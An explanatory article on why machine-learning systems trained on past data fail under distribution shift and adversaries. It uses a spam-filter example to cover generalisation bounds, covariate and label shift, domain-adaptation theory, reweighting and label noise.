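# Why changing and adversarial environments defeat systems trained on past data

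## What does a system trained on past data assume about the future?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of an engineer writing it by hand. In supervised learning, the most widespread form, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the animal in it, or a loan application with whether the borrower repaid. The program looks for a rule that reproduces the labels of past examples, and its users then apply the rule to inputs whose labels are not yet known. This works when the new cases follow the same statistical distribution as the old ones. Researchers call any departure from this condition *distribution shift*. It can happen because the world changes, because people adjust to the system, or because someone looks for inputs on which the rule fails.

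### From old mail to a rule

To build a spam filter, a mail provider might collect 50,000 old messages that users have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, set 10,000 aside, and train the filter on the other 40,000. The filter turns each message into a list $x$ of word counts, one for each word in a vocabulary. The label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A simple rule gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and classifies the message as spam if the total is above zero.

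The weights come from the training messages. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) introduces linear classification with the perceptron, a classic procedure that starts with all weights at zero. It picks a message that the current weights misclassify, adds the message's word counts to the weights if the message is spam, subtracts them if it is not, and repeats. Each missed spam message containing "prize" raises that word's weight. If some set of weights gets all 40,000 messages right, the procedure eventually finds one.

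Real mail is rarely that tidy, so most methods settle for the rule $h$ with the smallest average loss on the training messages:

$$\hat L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It can also weigh mistakes unequally, as in Seldin's fire alarm example, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. Minimising the average loss on past mail is called empirical risk minimisation. The provider wants to keep $L(h)$ small, which is the expected loss on mail that has not arrived yet, but $L(h)$ does not appear in the minimisation.

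A rule can have a much lower error on its sample than on the whole population. Seldin imagines a rule that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. A rule that memorises the answers makes no mistakes on the students in its sample. If the sample covers at most half of all students, the rule can only guess for the rest, and its expected error over all students is at least one quarter. This is why the provider set 10,000 messages aside. It tests the finished filter on them and, if the result is good enough, deploys the filter on live mail.

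### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

Using the test to predict performance on live mail assumes that all messages, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution. The distribution is the set of probabilities $P(x, y)$ with which the source produces each combination of message $x$ and label $y$. Statisticians call such messages independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The assumption can hold even if nobody knows what $P$ is, as long as $P$ doesn't change.

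In return the provider gets a guarantee. Suppose it fixes the rule $h$ and only then runs it on $n$ held-out messages. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the rule errs on message $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\bar Z$ be the average, which is the measured error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of bounded independent quantities, gives

$$P\left(\left|\bar Z - \mathbb{E}[\bar Z]\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

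Set the right-hand side equal to a failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, as *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) does line by line. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured and the true error rate then differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a filter errs on 2% of the held-out messages, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most 3.4%. The guarantee holds however the filter works and whatever language the mail is in.

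Halving the gap takes four times as many messages. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of an online textbook on deep learning, calculates that measuring an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 examples by the usual normal approximation, and roughly 15,000 by the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. Both figures allow for the worst case, an error rate near one half. For a filter that errs 2% of the time, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.3 points on 10,000 messages, so the 1.4-point margin is cautious.

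The argument uses the assumptions "independent" and "identically distributed" in different ways. It needs independence to apply Hoeffding's inequality. Spam tends to come in campaigns. If the 10,000 held-out messages are 100 campaigns of 100 near-copies each, and the filter gets every message in a campaign right or every one wrong, the test amounts to only 100 observations. The guaranteed gap is then 13.6 points instead of 1.4. Seldin notes that with dependent data, the measured error may approach the true one more slowly than the theorem guarantees, or not at all.

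Hoeffding's inequality does not require identically distributed data. That assumption enters one step later, when one replaces $\mathbb{E}[\bar Z]$ with the true error rate $L(h)$. Suppose the held-out messages arrived independently from January to June while the source drifted. The measured error still lies within 1.4 points of the filter's average error over those six months, but that average does not include July. A test set ten times as large would estimate the January-to-June average more precisely without providing any more information about July.

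The rule must also be fixed before the test. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out that the bound for a fixed classifier does not automatically hold when the same sample is used to train and test it. The bound also no longer applies if the designer looks at the test score, changes the model and tests again on the same messages. Picking the best of $M$ candidate rules replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the one-sided bound with $\ln(M/\delta)$. For a thousand candidates and 10,000 messages, this raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which is tolerable. But if the designer can choose any word weights, the formula for linear classifiers in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a useless margin of more than 100% for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10,000 messages.

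For large neural networks, the classical bounds are even less informative. A standard bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples, and modern networks often have more parameters than examples, so practitioners rely on held-out data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) accepts that the held-out bound is about as tight as a bound can be, but objects that it doesn't explain why the network does well. This matters when the source of the data changes, because without knowing why a network scores well, we have little reason to expect it to keep doing so.

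### Error rate, precision, recall and F1

An *error rate* counts missed spam and false alarms together. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out messages are spam, and the filter flags 900 of them along with 100 legitimate messages. It has missed 100 spam messages and raised 100 false alarms, so its error rate is 2%. A filter that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 10%, even though it would catch no spam.

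*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of true cases caught, here also 900 of 1,000. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, so it is low if either one is low. The idle filter has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

These measures are less certain than the error rate from the same test. Recall is calculated from only the 1,000 spam messages, so its guaranteed margin is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the error rate. The bound does not apply directly to F1 because F1 is not an average over cases.

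### Which part of the distribution moves

One can split the joint distribution into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The left-hand version combines how often each message occurs with how likely that message is to be spam. The right-hand version combines the share of spam with what spam and legitimate mail look like. The two are mathematically equivalent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ties the choice between them to the direction of cause, with $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ the convenient form when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Spam mostly fits this form, because the sender sets out to spam and then writes the message. In the usual kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

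In **covariate shift**, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Suppose the provider trained its filter on office mail and now takes on a university as a customer. Calls for papers become common and purchase orders rare, but any given message is as likely to be spam as it was before. The filter may still do worse, because it learned its weights for academic vocabulary from only a few examples. Covariate shift can also occur without any time passing. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the same online textbook, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited university students as healthy controls. The two groups were easy to tell apart by age, diet and hormones, which had nothing to do with the disease, and the textbook says conventional methods were unlikely to correct the mismatch.

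In **label shift**, also called prior probability shift or target shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose the police shut down a large network of hijacked computers, and the share of spam falls from 10% to 1%, while spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. The filter still catches 90% of spam and flags about 1.1% of legitimate mail. Out of 10,000 new messages, it catches 90 of the 100 spam messages and raises 110 false alarms. Precision drops from 90% to 45%, and F1 from 0.90 to 0.60. But the error rate also falls, from 2% to 1.2%, so a provider that watched only the error rate would think the filter had improved.

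**Concept drift** is a change over time in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between message and label. For years, most notices of a failed parcel delivery came from carriers. If criminals then copy the notice word for word, and most messages with that text become fraud, the weights the filter learned for those words favor the wrong label. Concept drift can also happen without any change in the messages, if users start to regard a kind of newsletter they used to want as spam.

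These categories overlap. In the label shift above, the chance that a flagged message is spam fell by half, so $P(y \mid x)$ changed even though $P(x \mid y)$ stayed the same. Writers who define concept drift only as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ therefore include many cases of label shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists a mixed case, sub-population shift, in which the source combines several groups and only their proportions change. Critics have found covariate shift and label shift individually too narrow for common tasks, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both.

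The right correction depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, one can retrain on the old messages, weighting each by how much more or less common it has become, provided that no new kind of message had probability zero before. Under label shift, one weights by class, which in the example means counting each old spam message at 0.1 and each legitimate one at 1.1. Under severe concept drift, one can do little except collect new labels. If the new distribution may differ from the old one in any way at all, no method of learning from the old data is reliable.

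*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that in its setting, where the task is to estimate the mix of classes in new data, label shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift using the unlabelled data alone. Suppose the spam filter's provider knows only that the share of flagged messages has dropped from 10% to 2%, and treats the filter's verdict as the only input. Under label shift, 1% of the new mail is spam. Under covariate shift, flagged messages are still 90% spam and unflagged ones still 1.1%, so 2.9% of the new mail is spam. Somebody has to read some of the new messages to find out which estimate is right.

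### What makes it move

The factors describe what changed. They leave open why, and any of the causes below can produce any of the shifts above.

The world often changes for reasons unrelated to the system. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a shopping site that keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas, and traffic cameras whose images slowly degrade as their lenses wear. The mail that a filter sorts also changes when tax season arrives, new products launch, or banks merge and change their names.

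Other changes happen because the system is in use. The same textbook section imagines a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. Seldin describes a network operator who predicts congestion on a link and reroutes traffic in response, which makes the prediction false even though nobody was trying to game the system. Similarly, a shop whose receipts keep landing in the spam folder will reword them. A test on old data cannot include such reactions, because people react to the deployed system and the test was run before deployment. Seldin therefore rules out the generalisation guarantees wherever deployment changes the environment.

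An opponent, unlike random noise, chooses his inputs with the filter in mind. A spammer can open an account with the provider, send himself drafts and see which ones reach the inbox. The filter's 2% error rate is an average over past mail, and he has no reason to send mail like that. He needs only one kind of message that gets through, and can then send a million copies, on which the filter's error rate is close to 100%. Crafting messages to get past the filter is called *evasion*. If the provider retrains on users' reports, he can also try *poisoning*, which means corrupting the training data. He uses a few thousand accounts he controls to mark his own messages as legitimate, so that the next version of the filter may let them through.

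## Why does more past data not help once the distribution has changed?

More data from the old source reduces the errors that come from having a small sample, but it doesn't help a filter handle a kind of message that the source never produced. If a filter starts to fail on such messages, the provider won't fix the problem by training it on 40 million old messages instead of 40,000.

### Two futures with the same past

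Let $A$ be the set of messages that contain a QR code. Suppose the old source never produced a message in $A$, but 20% of next year's mail will be in $A$. In one possible future, every message in $A$ is legitimate, such as an event ticket, parking permit or restaurant menu, and in another, every message in $A$ is fraud. Both futures have the same past and the same labels for all other messages.

The provider trains a filter $h$ on that past, by whatever method it likes. Because the past is the same, so is the filter. Take any message in $A$. If $h$ flags it, $h$ is wrong in the first future and right in the second. If $h$ lets it through, it is the other way round. Either way $h$ makes exactly one mistake on that message across the two futures, so over a year's mail

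$$\text{err}_1(h) + \text{err}_2(h) \ge P(A) = 0.2.$$

(The sum can exceed 0.2 because $h$ may also err outside $A$.) So at least one of the two errors is 10% or more. A filter that flags every QR code has an error of 0% in one future and 20% in the other. Tossing a coin for each code gives an error of 10% in both, and no method has a lower worst-case error.

This argument holds for any number of training messages. Unlabelled new mail doesn't help either. The provider could collect a million of next year's messages and see that a fifth of them contain QR codes, but those messages look the same in both futures.

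The argument holds only if $A$ had probability zero in the past. If one old message in 100,000 had contained a QR code, a sample of 40,000 would include none about two times in three, while a sample of 4 million would include about 40. So more past data can help with a rare kind of case, though slowly. The argument is also about the worst case. The provider may have good reasons to expect parking permits rather than fraud, but it didn't get those reasons from the training messages.

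Philosophers have known a version of this problem since 1946, when Nelson Goodman defined "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines it as green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The paper's machine learning version is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned the difference between cats and dogs, or it may have learned a rule that swaps the answers whenever the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training photos perfectly, and a network can represent either about as easily. Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail this way, but the standard theorems can't explain why it wouldn't. Something other than the data has to favor one rule over the other, and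 in practice it matters whether that something is reliable.

### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Old and new mail usually overlap a good deal, so one would like to know how much error a given amount of change can cause. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known answer. Call the old source $S$ and the new one $T$, and let $\mathcal H$ be the class of rules the method can choose from, such as all ways of weighting words. For every rule $h$ in the class,

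$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal H \Delta \mathcal H}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on old mail, which the held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how different the old and new inputs look, counting only differences that matter to rules in the class. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of old mail and some fraction of new mail. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. One can estimate it without spam labels by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. Strictly, this classifier has to come from the class of disagreements between two rules in $\mathcal H$. If the best such classifier errs on a fraction $e$ of an equal mix of old and new messages, half the divergence is $1 - 2e$. For example, if it gets 60% right, the value is 0.2.

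The third term is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on both sources:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves this minimum. Wherever $h$ errs on new mail, either $h^*$ errs too or the two rules disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on new mail. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old mail by at most half the divergence. The rules disagree on old mail only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Since $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$, combining these inequalities shows that $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)$ plus half the divergence plus $\lambda$.

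With 2% error on old mail, a half-divergence of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 1%, the bound is 23%. The true error may be far lower. But the provider can't even calculate the bound, because $\lambda$ includes $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, an error rate on new mail that can't be measured without new labels. Suppose every rule in the class lets QR codes through. Then $\lambda$ can be zero in the future where the codes are harmless but is at least 0.2 in the future where they are fraud, and the unlabelled mail is identical in both.

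A richer class of rules doesn't remove the problem. If the class contains a perfect rule for each future, $\lambda$ is zero in both. But those two rules agree on all old mail and disagree on 20% of new mail, so half the divergence is at least 0.2.

More data does improve one part of the bound. Estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabelled messages from each source adds a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

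where $d$ measures the richness of the class and equals 1,000 for weights on 1,000 words. For 10,000 messages from each source this comes to about 560 percentage points, and it takes some 260 million from each to get down to 5. After all that, the provider knows the divergence accurately and the divergence is as large as it was. Labelled new messages are worth more. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analyse training on a mix, with weight $\alpha$ on the error over new labelled cases and $1-\alpha$ on the error over old ones. The mixed error then differs from the true error on new cases by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda)$. With old data alone, $\alpha$ is zero and the whole gap remains.

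Aaronson and colleagues object to the bound because it is often too pessimistic to use. In their cat and dog example, the two rules agree on every old photo and disagree on every new one, so the divergence is at its maximum even though any sensible network would classify the new photos well.

Since the divergence is measurable, engineers have tried to shrink it by training on features that make old and new cases look alike while keeping the old task easy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can be insufficient if no single rule has a low error on both sources. It can also do harm. Suppose 10% of old mail is spam and 50% of new mail is. If the features make the two look identical, any filter that uses them flags the same share $f$ of each. Its error is at least $|f - 0.1|$ on old mail and at least $|f - 0.5|$ on new mail, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage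 points. Matching the features has removed the second term but moved the error into $\lambda$. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound of this kind for sources whose class frequencies differ.

### Covariate shift promises less than it seems to

Perhaps a cleverer method could beat the bound by studying the unlabelled new cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, settled this for a learner that has any number of labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, but no new labels. They considered three assumptions:

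1. The old and new inputs look alike, so the divergence is small.
2. Some rule in the class does well on both sources, so $\lambda$ is small.
3. Covariate shift holds, so any given input has the same label probabilities as before.

By the bound above, Assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough. Covariate shift with only one of them is not. For each of these failing pairs, there is an old source and a new source such that, for any method and any sample size, some labelling satisfies both assumptions in the pair but gives the method, with probability at least one half, an error of at least one half, which is about what random guessing would give.

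Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds, as an example from the paper shows. The old inputs lie on a line at the odd multiples of some tiny step, all with label 0, and the new inputs lie at the even multiples, all with label 1. Any stretch of the line contains about the same share of each, so the inputs look alike. No input occurs in both sources, so no input has changed its label, and covariate shift holds. But a rule that labels points by a single cut-off can only be right about one source at a time. Real mail is a bit like this. Few messages arrive twice word for word, so assuming that identical messages keep their labels constrains almost nothing unless one also assumes that *similar* messages have similar labels. The proofs of both theorems reuse the two-futures argument, with $A$ now covering all of the new inputs, so that the two errors add up to 1.

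The same paper describes a pair of tasks that raises concerns about reweighting old data to resemble new data. In a version of these tasks with mail, a filter uses only one number per message, the share of its area that images cover, and must label everything above a chosen cut-off as spam. Old messages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They are legitimate up to 0.7, spam from 0.7 to 0.9, and legitimate scanned invoices above 0.9. The best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies only the invoices, for an error of 10%. All of the new mail lies above 0.9.

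In the first task, the new mail is legitimate. The filter trained on unweighted old mail flags all of it, so its error is 100%. Reweighting puts all the weight on the old invoices, moves the cut-off up to 1, and brings the error to zero. In the second task, the new mail is spam, so the unweighted filter makes no mistakes and the reweighted one gets every message wrong. Both tasks have the same labelled old mail and the same unlabelled new mail, so the provider can't tell which one it faces.

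In the example as it stands, the second task violates covariate shift because messages above 0.9 used to be legitimate, and reweighting was never meant to handle that. But the same problem occurs when covariate shift holds. The proof of one theorem uses the odd and even points again, placing old and new messages above 0.9 at interleaved positions. Covariate shift then holds because no exact value occurs in both sets.

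### What a reweighted example is worth

Even when the past contains every kind of case and the labels haven't changed, so that reweighting is the right correction, the resulting estimate can depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose 1% of the provider's 10,000 held-out messages are in Portuguese, but half of all mail will be after an expansion into Brazil. To estimate the filter's future error, the provider weights each Portuguese message by $0.5/0.01 = 50$ and each of the others by $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.505$. This is the same as averaging the error rate on the 100 Portuguese messages with the rate on the other 9,900, so half of the estimate depends on just 100 messages.

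If the outcome for a single message has variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{0.25\,\sigma^2}{100} + \frac{0.25\,\sigma^2}{9{,}900} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{396}.$$

An ordinary average over 396 messages would be just as uncertain, so the 10,000 messages are worth 396. For arbitrary weights $w_i$, the same calculation gives the *effective sample size*

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

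which here is $10{,}000^2 / 252{,}525 \approx 396$. The same number takes the place of $n$ in Hoeffding's inequality, and the guaranteed margin grows from 1.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

More past data helps in this case, but the provider needs about 250,000 old messages to get the precision that 10,000 new ones would give. If only one old message in 10,000 had been in Portuguese, a sample of 10,000 old messages would give the precision of only 4 new ones, and a single message would carry half the weight in the estimate. If none had been in Portuguese, the weight for Portuguese messages would be 0.5 divided by zero, so no valid weighting would exist. The two-futures argument would then apply with $P(A) = 0.5$, which means an error of at least 25% in one of the futures.

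The provider in this example also knew the weights, because it only had to count languages. If messages were instead described by a thousand word counts, it would have to estimate how much more common each possible message had become. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) reports that Ben-David and Urner showed this estimate can require an unrealistically large sample of new inputs.

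### Guarantees for restricted change

More optimistically, not every imaginable change is a realistic possibility, and ruling some out in advance makes guarantees possible again. Such an assumption may be hard to check, but so is the i.i.d. assumption it replaces, which *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) counts among the claims that nobody can test or verify even in principle. That seems a little strong, since a classifier that easily separates last year's mail from this year's is good evidence against a single unchanging source. But no test on existing mail can confirm that next year's will come from the same source.

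**Bounded density ratios.** One restriction limits how much more common any input can become. Let $C$ be the smallest ratio of past to future probability over all inputs. Ben-David shows that if $C$ is above zero and covariate shift holds, the error on new cases is at most the error on old ones divided by $C$. For the Portuguese mail, $C = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the bound is 50 times the old error. A filter with 0.1% error on old mail will have at most 5% on new mail, but for a filter with 2% error the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the labels are so noisy that no rule can get below 2% on old mail, more past data can't produce a useful guarantee.

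Past data may not be enough even when every input was at least half as likely in the past as it will be in the future. Ben-David reports a theorem that assumes this, and also that the learner knows a very simple class of rules containing one that is perfect on the new cases. For some such classes, the number of old and new samples combined must still be about the square root of the number of possible inputs. If each message is described by which of 1,000 words it contains, that is around $2^{500}$ messages.

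If we also assume that similar inputs mostly have the same label, we can predict well by giving each new case the label of its nearest old neighbour. But in the guarantee for this method, the part of the error that depends on sample size falls only as $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of old examples and $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many examples.

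Once new mail arrives, the provider can count the message types it knows about, but this can't show that its list is complete. A single new type that was absent from the past data makes $C$ zero, and Aaronson and colleagues concede that $C$ is zero in most of the cases people care about.

Aaronson and colleagues propose a way around this. They assume that the true rule depends on only $k$ of the $n$ features, and they restrict the learner to rules that also use at most $k$. A rule that fits enough training data will then also work on any new source where the features that matter have the same or nearly the same distribution as before. All the other features can change in any way. The number of examples required grows only with $k \log n$. Under this approach, the cat and dog network still works, provided the learner prefers the rule that ignores the pixel. Similarly, a preference for fewer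 features favours "green", which uses one feature of an emerald, over "grue", which uses two, colour and date.

The features that matter include both those the learned rule uses and those the true rule uses. The provider knows which features the learned rule uses and can compare their distribution in old and new mail without any labels, but it can't do this for the true rule's features because it doesn't know the true rule. The grue example also shows that the assumption excludes concept drift, where the labels really do depend on the date. The date is then one of the features that matter, and past and future dates never overlap. When no rule is perfect, the guarantee includes $\lambda$ again.

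A related approach is to train on many different sources and hope that whatever works on all of them works on the next. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of sources this takes. But the sources themselves must be random draws from some fixed population of sources, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to sources instead of individual examples. The sample size is therefore the number of sources, so ten million messages from three customers count as three observations.

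**Recurring regimes.** The last restriction is that the world switches among a few states and has visited each of them before. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, works this out for two states, calm and crisis. If crises made up a share $\pi$ of the training data and will make up a share $q$ of the future, a model's error rises by exactly

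$$(q - \pi)(R_1 - R_0),$$

where $R_1$ is its error in a crisis and $R_0$ its error in calm times. A filter that errs on 2% of mail in ordinary weeks and 12% during spam waves, trained on 5% wave and deployed into 25%, loses 2 percentage points. If the shares match, it loses nothing.

So one needs to forecast $q$. Poudel tried this on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using five kinds of model that predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each model was trained on eight years and tested on the next two, across 84 such windows. When the forecast used how much of the two test years was actually crisis, the predicted loss had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the actual loss. When it used only the training data, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones almost perfectly, but the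 timing of future crises was not in the training data.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and both correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The 0.73 correlation is partly a product of arithmetic, because the mismatch in crisis shares is a factor in both quantities. The forecast that failed was weak because it used the probability that a calm day turns into a crisis day as a stand-in for the crisis share of the next two years. A better method might predict that share more accurately, though it would still have few crises to learn from.

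Suppose a calm day is followed by a crisis day with probability 0.01, and a crisis day by a calm one with probability 0.04. By Poudel's formula, blocks of trading days must then be 185 days long to be nearly independent, so 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, contain only 10 blocks. Recording prices every minute over those eight years would not add another crisis to the data.

The two-futures argument applies again if the training data contain no crisis. Poudel proves that no amount of calm data can reduce the loss below a minimum, stated as the probability of entering a crisis times half the divergence between the calm and crisis states. Under the paper's own definition of divergence, the proof supports only half that value, the same factor of one half as in the QR code example.

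*Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) gives guarantees for systems with any finite number of states, which also depend on how much information the learner has gathered in each state. A state that the system rarely visits remains poorly known however long the record is. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the idea to programs that repeatedly choose an action and observe how well it worked. The program keeps separate estimates for each regime. When its prediction errors jump, it checks which stored regime best explains the latest observations and reloads those estimates, so a returning regime doesn't have to be learned again. This check requires some outcomes from after the switch. If no stored regime fits well enough, the program creates a new one.

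## How does unpredictability differ from statistical noise?

Nobody can predict which message a user will sort into the wrong folder by accident or what a spammer will try next. With enough mail, a provider can make the users' mistakes almost harmless. More mail doesn't offer the same protection against the spammer, because he looks at the filter trained on it and adjusts.

### Why noise averages out

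Suppose users mislabel 20% of all messages, and each slip is independent of the others and equally likely for every message. Of 1,000 training messages that contain the word "prize", 900 are really spam. Users will report about 740 as spam, namely 80% of the 900 and 20% of the other 100. The actual count will typically be off by a dozen or so. A provider that knows the slip rate $\eta$ can undo the distortion:

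$$\frac{0.74 - \eta}{1 - 2\eta} = \frac{0.54}{0.6} = 0.9.$$

With 100,000 such messages, the typical deviation in the reported share falls from 1.3 percentage points to 0.13, because the random error in an average of $n$ independent terms shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

This works because the labeling errors have a fixed rate, which the provider can subtract, and because they are independent of each other, so they mostly cancel. The errors also don't depend on the filter. If someone could read the filter's current weights and mislabel the messages that move them furthest in the wrong direction, the same 20% of wrong labels would add up instead of cancelling.

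### Risk, uncertainty and an opponent

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under *risk*, we don't know what will happen, but we do know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. Knight's example is a champagne maker who loses bottles to bursting. Nobody knows which bottles will burst, but about the same share bursts every year, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under *uncertainty*, the case is too unlike earlier ones for us to estimate the odds from past records.

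Users' mistakes are a risk in this sense. So is the chance that a held-out test on 10,000 messages gives a misleading error rate, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds that chance. Whether QR codes in next year's messages will be fraudulent is a case of uncertainty, because no old message contained one.

Machine learning researchers more often ask whether more information would remove the unpredictability. If half the recipients of a newsletter want it and half don't, a filter that uses only the text will be wrong about half the time, however much mail it has trained on. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, or irreducible randomness. If a filter does badly on Portuguese mail because its training set contained only ten Portuguese messages, the uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and training on more Portuguese mail will fix it. The boundary between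 the two depends on the filter's inputs. A filter that also used data on which newsletters each recipient had opened before could predict much of what looked random from the text alone.

None of these categories fits a fraudster well. He isn't a risk, because fraud has no stable rate that the provider can treat as a cost. Knight's uncertainty comes closer, since nobody knows the odds, but it leaves out that the fraudster reacts. In the QR code example, the provider could toss a coin for each code and be sure of a 10% error, because the future was already settled, whatever the filter did. A fraudster who chooses after seeing the filter will use QR codes if it passes them and put his link in an attachment if it blocks them. In the second case, the provider has blocked everyone's parking permits without stopping the fraud.

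A fraudster's next move depends on the filter the provider builds from its data, so it is neither irreducibly random nor quite a matter of ignorance. More data cures ignorance of a fact that stays the same while the data is collected, but the fraudster's move can change in response to the filter. Theorists therefore model the situation as a game in which the learner picks a method and the opponent picks the worst data for that method. Any guarantee has to hold even for that data, so nobody has to assign probabilities to the opponent's moves.

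### Wrong labels by chance and by design

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much harm random labelling mistakes can do. They imagine a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Sometimes the officer misses hidden contraband, or arrests an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in their luggage. Each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, independently of the traveller and of the other labels. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about who is a smuggler.

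Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $d$ of cases. It contradicts the officer's label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The share of labels it contradicts is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$ and contradicts a share $\eta$. Any rule with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ contradicts at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$ more. Noise narrows the gap between the true rule and the bad ones, but the true rule stays ahead. So the learner can pick the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, provided it has enough examples to make out the gap. With $N$ candidate rules and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

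$$m = \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

examples are enough.

For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives about 7,900 examples without noise and 22,000 with 20% of the labels wrong, or 2.8 times as many. With 40% wrong it gives 25 times as many, and with 49% wrong 2,500 times as many, or about 20 million. These totals are higher than necessary. With clean labels, about 200 examples are enough, by a sharper argument in the same paper, and Laird had already calculated a better bound for noisy labels. The learner doesn't need to be told $\eta$, because the smallest share of labels that any rule contradicts is a good estimate of it. The true rule contradicts a share $\eta$ of the labels, and every other rule contradicts more.

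Angluin and Laird show with a small example that the result depends on every case having the same noise rate. In terms of mail, suppose all messages are legitimate and a tenth of them are shop newsletters. Users report 60% of the newsletters as spam, and 48% of the other messages. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is still under half. But the true rule contradicts all of those wrong labels, while a rule that flags the newsletters contradicts only 47.2% of the labels. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest contradictions will therefore tend to pick the wrong one, and more data will make that more likely. This happens even though no one is trying to mislead the learner, because users mislabel one kind of message more often than the rest.

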